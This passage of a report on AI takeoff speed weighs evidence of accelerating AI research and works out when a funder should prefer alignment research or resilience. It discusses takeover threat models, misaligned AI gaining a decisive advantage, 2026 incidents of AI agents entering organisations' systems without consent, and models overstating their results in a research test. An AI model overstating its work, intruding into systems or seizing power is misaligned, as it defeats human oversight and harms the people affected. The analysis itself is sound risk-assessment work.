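The paper's simulations also need a guess about how far software can improve before reaching its limits. Forethought based this guess on interviews and had other people review the results. In the comments, one author accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allowed, so a very dramatic explosion is more likely than the simulations imply.

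### Does AI research keep accelerating?

Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Forethought describes this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose AI does all of the research, so that research speeds up in proportion to software, and the first doubling of software takes two months. The next nine doublings then depend heavily on *r*:

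| *r* | Time for all ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 9 years | 29 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 2 months |
| 1.2 | About 13 months | 3 weeks |
| 2 | About 7 months | 3 days |

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. Forethought's central guess is about 1.2, but its range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both fast and slow takeoffs.

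The table leaves out computing power, which is what most of the argument is about. Researchers test ideas by training models, and an AI that has ten times as many ideas doesn't get ten times as many chips to test them on. Suppose experiments take up 60% of a research project's time, and AI can't shorten them. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would finish only 1.7 times as fast.

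People who expect the acceleration to continue think AI will also get better at choosing experiments, and so need fewer of them. Forecasters call this skill "research taste". According to METR's note, two developments drive the early dates in the AI Futures Model, full automation of coding and superhuman research taste.

Limited computing power could also slow software progress because some algorithms only help in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a model design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard one in a small run, but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. In that case, some apparent software progress comes from having more chips, and it would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic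 progress every few months, which is too short a time for this effect to distort the figures much, and concludes that it probably isn't a significant drag. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale.

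Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

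METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

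Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the finding is a bigger deal than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the help that researchers must be getting:

1. AI capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms alone have to supply the extra speed. Cotra estimates that they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. (If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, for example, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.)
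2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which no amount of hiring could achieve.

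The calculation counts against a fast takeoff, because if a tenfold speed-up in labour only doubles the rate of progress, the bottlenecks are already large. Cotra nevertheless thinks the speed-up could compound extremely rapidly, and that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that time.

How fast the speed-up grows matters more than how large it is now. If progress stays at twice the old rate, ten years of progress at the old rate will take five years. If the rate jumps to four times the old one and then doubles every year, the same progress will take 21 months, which is still a slow takeoff or close to one. If the rate instead doubles every three months after that jump, the same progress will take about ten months. METR's estimate covers one year of faster progress, which is too little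 to tell these cases apart.

### A speed-up that happened once?

Even if the doubling is real, AI may not have caused it. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in mid-to-late 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain it. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 but do show one in late 2025, so Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

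Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the first half of this story. The best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. If each company speeds up once and then improves at a steady rate, progress is not compounding.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a related explanation, in which one unusually good model made a sudden jump and the underlying rate stayed the same. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI.) But those models are consistent with nostalgebraist's account, in which the rate increased once and stayed higher. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what has kept it going.

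Even on the sceptical reading, AI research is moving faster than forecasters expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In its December 2025 update, the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back, largely because it expected less help from AI at this stage. If METR is right about the 80%, the project should reverse some of that delay.

### What Google, Epoch AI and Kaplan add

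By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true. Cotra argues that a company needs more and more research labour just to keep up its old pace, and AI could be supplying that labour without raising the pace. AI may also have become more useful between October and November. But the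 report deserves more weight on whether progress has sped up, because it described an assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview.

Google's result lowers the chance that a fast takeoff has already begun across the industry. One could still begin later, because a lab's progress could stay steady until AI takes over the remaining human tasks.

Epoch AI tested one of those tasks in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed method they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

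This is good evidence that those two models couldn't replace the researchers who come up with new methods. It is weak evidence against the speed-up at Anthropic, because a company can go much faster when AI writes the code and runs the experiments to test people's ideas. It matters more for future progress, because if humans still have to invent the methods, invention becomes the bottleneck and the table of doublings doesn't apply. But the evidence comes from a single task, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

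In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This holds whether people or AIs invented the algorithms. Kaplan also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, less than outsiders had assumed. So a takeoff might not need much larger training runs, which removes one reason to expect a slow one. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Labs use it to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model, so a shortage of chips could still slow the research.

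Kaplan's article also has data on three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model is much better than anything Anthropic has released, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Estimates of takeoff speed based on public models are therefore out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are also getting harder to measure. Companies could help by publishing more data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing the share of AI research that AI performs. A steep rise in that share would be a better warning of a fast takeoff than any one benchmark.

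The evidence from late 2026 should raise a funder's probability that AI research will speed up a lot. It should cause a smaller increase in their probability of a takeoff lasting only months, because nobody has yet shown that the acceleration causes further acceleration.

### From a fast takeoff to a weight for the band

A fast takeoff leads to the worst scenario band only if it also gives one system a decisive strategic advantage, and that system threatens humanity only if it is misaligned. The weight that matters for AI takeover is therefore a product:

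*weight = chance of a fast takeoff × chance of a decisive advantage, given a fast takeoff × chance of misalignment, given both*

Suppose a funder is 80% sure that AI will automate AI research and uses Forethought's 20% as the chance that a fast takeoff follows. The first factor is then 16%. If the other two factors are 50% and 40% (invented figures), the weight is about 3%. Using Forethought's 60% instead of 20% raises it to about 10%. So someone who expects a fast takeoff may still give this band a fairly small weight, and someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely can't treat the weight as zero.

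Each later factor has to be conditional on the earlier ones, because the three tend to go together. A funder might think AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned in general but a 40% chance if developers have only three months to find and fix the problem. Using 20% for the three-month scenario would give it half the weight it should have. The funder also has to avoid counting misalignment twice, because the earlier formula for takeover risk uses the chance that an AI is misaligned and attempts takeover. If the weight already includes misalignment, the formula should instead use the chance that an AI attempts takeover given that it is misaligned.

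The chance of a decisive advantage depends partly on what drives the takeoff. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. A software-only loop needs no new factories, so the leading company could go through it alone and in secret. A loop that includes chip production needs suppliers, machines and energy from many companies and countries, so it would probably take longer and leave power more widely spread.

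Differences between companies matter too. If two companies start out equally good, and one doubles its pace of improvement while the other keeps to the old pace, the first will be a year of ordinary progress ahead after 12 months. The contrast between Anthropic and Google DeepMind would produce a gap like this if it were real and lasted. But nostalgebraist thinks the same speed-up reaches one company after another, so the companies take turns in the lead. That would make the band with several capable systems more likely.

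The remaining probability covers the other two bands, futures with no catastrophe, and combinations that fall between bands. Limited rogue AI is especially hard to weight. The incidents of 2026 show that AIs already do damage outside human control, so the chance of another incident is close to 100%. But a funder needs to know the chance of an incident that kills many people, which the forecasts above don't estimate.

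### How the camps weigh the bands

None of the main camps has published a probability for each of the three bands, so we have to infer their weights from what they argue and recommend.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They don't put a number on takeoff speed, and their argument doesn't depend on it, because they expect the AI to win whether it becomes superintelligent quickly or slowly. In effect, they treat misalignment and a decisive advantage as nearly certain once somebody builds such a system. They want an international ban on building it, backed by controls on advanced chips. They don't consider either resilience or alignment research a realistic solution on its own.

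Kokotajlo thinks a fast takeoff with a decisive advantage is much more likely than most people do. In 2024 he told The New York Times that there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. That number covers every way it could happen, so it can't be used as the probability of a single scenario. In the exchange with Buterin he conceded that having several companies close together at the frontier would improve the odds, which suggests that he doesn't treat a decisive advantage as certain.

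Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, have worked on how to slow a takeoff. Their paper *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that companies log what they use their chips for and publish the totals. In its example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They think auditors could keep the error in such figures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If this worked, it would lower the first factor in the product rather than prepare for the band.

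Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at the British research agency ARIA, plans for a slow takeoff. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in January 2026, Ammann described two ways it could go wrong: domination by a rogue AI or a single group, and chaos among competing AIs or groups. Ammann's proposed remedies include software with mathematical proofs of security, better oversight of AI systems, and AI tools that help rivals strike bargains. Most of these count as resilience as this report uses the term, and they do the most good in the band with several capable systems. However, these recommendations are not evidence of how likely that band is.

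### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject a fast takeoff. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. New methods first have to become useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners got little out of electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, and the redesign took decades. In work where mistakes are dangerous, such as driving or medicine, people also have to build trust in AI slowly, through real-world experience.

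Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI can be very capable without having much power to do harm, because people decide what it may control. Companies can limit its permissions, monitor it, audit it and build in circuit breakers, as they already do with other complex systems. People will also have AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that one system would get far enough ahead of the others to take over, and they don't think safety depends on solving alignment first.

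Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience because experts disagree deeply about AI and aren't likely to agree soon. A policy that suits one view may do harm if another is correct. For example, if governments restrict powerful AI to a few companies because they fear superintelligence, they concentrate power and create single points of failure. The restrictions also get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help in most futures, including whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They also want to keep the market competitive, partly through open models, so that society doesn't depend on one system.

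They decline to put a probability on existential risk from AI. In a 2024 essay, they argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no similar past events to learn from and nobody can check their skill at predicting such rare events. This is a fair criticism of all such estimates, including the ones multiplied together above. But a funder dividing a budget still has to weight the scenarios, and refusing to prepare for a fast takeoff amounts to giving it a weight near zero.

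The evidence from 2026 only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Epoch AI's test and Google's report suggest that human researchers still matter a great deal, and adoption would stay slow even if work inside the labs sped up greatly. But slow adoption limits only what AI does with people's consent, and the agents in the 2026 incidents entered real organisations' systems without it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that isolated test systems and live monitoring would have prevented most of these intrusions.

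Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is also in tension with itself, since open models shorten the time left to build defences. And measures that help in most futures, such as incident reports and audits, would do little against a superintelligence with a decisive lead. Narayanan and Kapoor can set that case aside because they think it won't happen. A funder who gives it a 3% or 10% chance has to compare what would be lost in that case with what resilience gains in all the others.

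## At what probability does the ranking flip?

The ranking of alignment research and resilience depends on how likely each scenario band is and on what the next dollar achieves within it. A funder can therefore have good reason to prefer alignment research even if they think a fast takeoff is unlikely, or resilience even if they think it is likely. A short formula combines the two factors and gives the break-even probability.

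### Two bands

Suppose there are only two bands, a fast takeoff with probability *p* and a slow takeoff with probability 1 − *p*. *R* is the marginal value of resilience in a slow takeoff, and resilience is worth nothing in a fast one. *A-slow* and *A-fast* are the marginal values of alignment research. The next dollar is then worth:

*resilience = (1 − p) × R*

*alignment research = (1 − p) × A-slow + p × A-fast*

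These are equal when:

*p = (R − A-slow) ÷ (R − A-slow + A-fast)*

If *R* is greater than *A-slow*, resilience is better below this probability and alignment research is better above it.

For example, if *R* is 3, *A-slow* is 1 and *A-fast* is 4, the break-even probability is 2 ÷ 6, or one third. (All the values in this section are illustrative, with no data behind them. They could stand for thousandths of a percentage point of risk removed per $1 million, but the unit cancels out.)

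If *A-fast* is only 0.5, perhaps because a fast takeoff leaves too little time to finish the research, the break-even probability rises to 80%. Two funders who both think a fast takeoff is 50% likely should make opposite choices if one expects alignment research to help in a fast takeoff and the other shares MIRI's doubts.

If *R* is less than *A-slow*, alignment research is better in both bands, so the ranking never flips and the formula gives a probability below zero or above 100%.

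The table shows how the break-even probability changes when one value changes and the others stay the same.

| Change from the original example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Resilience is worth 1 in a fast takeoff instead of 0 | 40% |
| Crowding cuts *A-slow* from 1 to 0.04 | 43% |
| *R* is 1.5 instead of 3 | 11% |
| *R* is less than 1 | None: alignment research always wins |

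The probability at which the ranking flips changes little if resilience is worth slightly more than nothing in a fast takeoff. It changes much more if resilience is worth half as much in a slow takeoff, which could easily happen if public alarm brought in a lot of other money for the same defences.

### Which probability goes into the formula?

In many futures, no catastrophe would happen even without either kind of work. These futures add nothing to either total, so *p* should be the fast band's share of the futures in which the money matters. Suppose a funder gives a 3% weight to a fast takeoff in which a misaligned AI has a decisive advantage, and another 3% to dangerous slow takeoffs. Then *p* is 50% rather than 3%, and alignment research is worth more in the original example. Resilience would be worth more only if dangerous slow takeoffs had a weight above 6%.

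For the same reason, the overall level of AI risk doesn't affect the ranking by itself. If every value in both bands is ten times smaller, the break-even probability is still one third. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) has a similar result in a model of how AI companies divide their computing power. In its main case, a 12-month pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. With the same proportional benefit, the pause cuts a 25% probability to about 10%, and a 5% one to about 2%. This rescaling changed only the levels of risk. So two funders may have the same break-even probability even if one is much more worried about AI than the other.

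### How governments use the same test

British officials do a similar calculation when they choose between public projects. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) defines a switching value as the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being good value for money. Officials have to calculate switching values for their preferred option, such as the value at which it would become less attractive than another option on the shortlist. The break-even probability is a switching value of this kind for takeoff speed.

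HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an imaginary project with an initial investment of £2 million, other costs of £958,000 and benefits worth £3.54 million. The investment could rise to £2.582 million before total costs equalled benefits. Officials can then ask whether the investment is likely to go 29% over budget, which is easier than predicting its exact cost.

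A funder can use the break-even probability in the same way. If it is 33%, the funder doesn't need to know whether the probability of a fast takeoff is 12% or 27%, because resilience is better in both cases. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue similarly that estimates of catastrophic risk needn't be perfectly accurate, since it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. But it doesn't help a funder whose plausible range runs from 10% to 60%, because the break-even probability falls within that range.

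The other inputs have switching values too. Suppose *p* is 20%, so that resilience wins by 2.4 to 1.6 in the original example. Alignment research would catch up if *A-fast* doubled from 4 to 8, or if *R* fell by a third, from 3 to 2. The funder should probably worry more about *R*, because a one-third overestimate is an ordinary mistake. HM Treasury tells officials to lower their initial estimates of benefits because project planners tend to be too optimistic. Advocates of alignment research may be just as optimistic, so a funder should adjust the estimates for both resilience and alignment research.

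### Three bands

Adding limited rogue AI makes the comparison more realistic. Suppose the next dollar has these values:

| Scenario band | Alignment research | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 4 | 0.01 |
| Slow takeoff | 2 | 3 |
| Limited rogue AI | 0.5 | 1 |

A funder who gives the bands weights of 60%, 30% and 10% would value alignment research at 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 3.05. The same calculation for resilience gives 1.01. Other weights give different results:

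| Weights (fast, slow, limited) | Alignment research | Resilience | Better use of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 3.05 | 1.01 | Alignment research |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 1.95 | 1.80 | Alignment research |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 1.75 | 2.10 | Resilience |

With weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, alignment research scores higher overall, even though resilience is better in bands that make up 80% of the probability. Resilience leads by only 1 point in a slow takeoff and 0.5 against a limited rogue AI, while alignment research leads by almost 4 points in a fast takeoff.

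If limited rogue AI keeps its 30% weight, the ranking flips when the fast takeoff has a weight of about 17%. This break-even point depends on how the rest of the probability is divided between the other two bands. It is 20% if all of the rest goes to the slow takeoff, and 11% if it all goes to limited rogue AI. A funder with these values should therefore choose alignment research if the fast takeoff has a weight above 20%, and resilience if it has a weight below 11%. Between those two figures, the choice also depends on how likely the funder thinks each of the other bands is.

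Now suppose the funder keeps the weights at 60%, 30% and 10% but expects alignment research to do little good in a fast takeoff, and so values it at only 0.5 there. The total for alignment research falls from 3.05 to 0.95, which puts resilience ahead with 1.01. A lead of 0.06 is far too small to justify moving a large budget, but it shows that even with a high probability of a fast takeoff, the ranking also depends on the values inside each band.

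People can therefore argue about takeoff speed when they actually disagree about what the money would achieve. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might choose resilience because alignment research would come too late, while someone who expects a slow one might choose it because there would be time to build defences.

### Adding the benefits outside AI

So far, resilience has counted only when it helps against AI. Let *N* be what the next dollar for resilience achieves against catastrophes that AI didn't cause. If *N* is the same in both bands, the formula becomes:

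*p = (R + N − A-slow) ÷ (R − A-slow + A-fast)*

In the original two-band example, the break-even probability rises from 33% to 50% when *N* is 1, and to 67% when *N* is 2. Once *N* exceeds 4, resilience ranks higher even if a fast takeoff is certain, because it does more good against other disasters than alignment research does against AI.

But a fast takeoff might make the preparations useless soon after people pay for them. If *N* is 1 in a slow takeoff and 0 in a fast one, the break-even probability rises only to 43%.

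The ranking is much more sensitive in the three-band example with weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, because alignment research leads by only 0.15. An *N* of 0.2 is enough to reverse the ranking.

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) shows a similar reversal between two projects that reduce global catastrophic risk (GCR). One tracks asteroids and deflects dangerous ones for $7.5 billion, and the other stores a year's food for everyone for $1.8 trillion. If the only danger is an asteroid or comet, tracking removes about 20 times as much risk per dollar as storing food. If nuclear war also counts, storing food removes two and a half times as much as tracking, and the probability that it is the better choice rises from 0.1% to 80%. Barrett's inputs are also only illustrative, but the example shows how much the ranking can depend on which disasters the funder includes.

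*N* also depends on which harms a funder counts. Shulman and Thornley quote Toby Ord's estimates of about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century and about a 0.1% chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. A funder who wants to save lives could reasonably give resilience a large *N*, but *N* might be much smaller for a funder who counts only permanent losses.

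The overall level of AI risk affects the ranking only once the formula includes *N*. If *N* stays at 1 but every AI value in the original two-band example falls to a tenth of its size, resilience is worth more than alignment research at every probability, because its benefits outside AI already exceed the 0.4 that alignment research is worth in a fast takeoff. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe may therefore prefer resilience for reasons unrelated to AI.

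HM Treasury advises officials to compare totals of this kind only between options that serve the same objective. So a funder concerned only with AI risk should set *N* to zero. A funder who includes *N* should also include any benefits that alignment research has outside AI risk.

### When is it worth paying to find out?

A funder could spend some of the budget on research into takeoff speed before choosing. The value of information is how much better the funder expects to do with the answer than without it. If the funder would make the same choice whatever the research found, the answer is worth nothing for this decision.

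Suppose a funder has $100 million, thinks a fast takeoff is 20% likely, and uses the values from the original two-band example, without any benefits outside AI. Assume these values stay the same however much the funder spends. Without a forecast of takeoff speed, the funder chooses resilience and gets an expected 2.4 per dollar. With a perfect forecast, the funder would choose alignment research in a fast takeoff and resilience in a slow one, for an expected 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.2 per dollar. The forecast is therefore worth up to $25 million, because the remaining $75 million would do as much good as $100 million without it.

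If the funder thinks a fast takeoff is only 2% likely, a perfect forecast is worth less than $3 million, because the funder would almost always still choose resilience after seeing it.

Real research is never perfect, so these figures are upper limits. Suppose a study could only move the funder's probability from 20% to either 10% or 30%. Both are below the break-even probability of 33%, so the study isn't worth buying for this decision. Another study might have a one in four chance of raising the probability to 50%, and otherwise lower it to 10%. The funder would switch to alignment research at 50%, which raises the expected return, averaged over both results, from 2.4 to 2.65 per dollar. That study is worth up to about $9 million.

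Under Barrett's formula, research can have some value even when it doesn't change which option is best, provided it is cheap and removes enough uncertainty. But a funder with a fixed budget and only two options gets the same result if the research doesn't change their choice.

Switching values also help show which question to study. In this example, resilience stops being better if *p* rises from 20% to 33%, or if *R* falls from 3 to 2. A trial of whether hospitals can run without their computers might change the choice more often than another forecast of AI progress would, and it might give an answer sooner.

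Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Ord, writing for Forethought, thinks the uncertainty about when AI will transform the world is very unlikely to go away until the transformation is upon us. By then it would be too late for all but the bluntest responses. A funder can reduce this risk by starting with work that helps show whether more is justified. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest using some of the early work on electricity loss in this way. HM Treasury similarly recommends considering whether a project can stay flexible, but warns that assessing this often requires a probability for each scenario, which can make the results look more accurate than they are.

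### Why not use one average scenario?

Asking what would help most in an average takeoff can give the wrong answer, even when the average is correct.

A funder who is unsure how long takeoff will last should work out what each option is worth in each possible takeoff and then average those values, rather than plan for the average length. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a two-month takeoff and a 20% chance of a ten-year one. Using the values from the original two-band example, alignment research is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1, or 3.4, and resilience is worth 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. The average length is just over two years, which counts as a slow takeoff, so a funder who planned for it would choose resilience, by 3 to 1, even though resilience does less than a fifth as much good on average.

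The average scenario may also be one that nobody expects. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers separate plans for different levels of political will. Strong international cooperation might give people ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. Without it, a leading company might be only two to nine months ahead. A plan for the average of these, about five years, would be too hurried if there were cooperation and far too slow if there weren't.

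Planning only for the most likely scenario can also mislead. In the three-band example with weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, slow takeoff is the most likely band and resilience is better in it, but alignment research has the higher total across all three bands. Ord makes the same point about Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that forecast, the chance of arrival is 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. Planning only for the next term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

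Officials face this problem with climate change. For projects that last until 2040 or later, HM Treasury tells them to consider at least two scenarios, one with 2°C of warming and one with 4°C. A sea wall built for 3°C could be a waste of money at 2°C and useless at 4°C.

Risk can vary greatly within a single scenario band. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The risk rises from about 0.5% a month at the start to a rate equivalent to about 70% a month by the end. A defence that worked for the first year would cover two-thirds of the takeoff but only a small part of the danger, so a funder who valued it by the share of time it covered would greatly overestimate *R*.

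### Should the winner get everything?

The ranking applies to the next dollar and can change as money is spent. Suppose people have spent $500 million on alignment research and $100 million on resilience. The funder gives the three bands weights of 10%, 60% and 30%, so the next dollar is worth 1.75 for alignment research and 2.10 for resilience. Suppose also that the next dollar's value in each field is inversely proportional to the total already spent there.

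A funder with $10 million should give all of it to resilience, because the next dollar there would still be worth 1.91. After $20 million, the next dollar is worth the same in either field. To keep the two equal from then on, the funder should give about 81 cents of each additional dollar to alignment research, because it is the larger field and its returns fall more slowly.

| Funder's budget | To resilience | To alignment research |
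|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $50 million | $26 million | $24 million |
| $200 million | $55 million | $145 million |

In every row, the first dollar should go to resilience, but the largest funder should give it little more than a quarter of the money. Denkenberger and colleagues also note that preparing for a loss of industry can deserve large-scale funding even if it is no more cost-effective than AI safety, since people who fund work on existential risk already pay for causes besides AI safety, such as preventing engineered pandemics.

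The smooth decline in value is a simplification. If manual controls for power stations cost $40 million and do nothing until they are finished, the funder should compare the whole project with $40 million of alignment research. Paying for half would be a mistake unless someone else was likely to pay for the rest.

Funders also need to know what other funders are doing. If ten funders with $20 million each all see that the next dollar is worth more in resilience than in alignment research, they could add $200 million to resilience at once. The next dollar would then be worth only 0.70 in resilience, but still 1.75 in alignment research.
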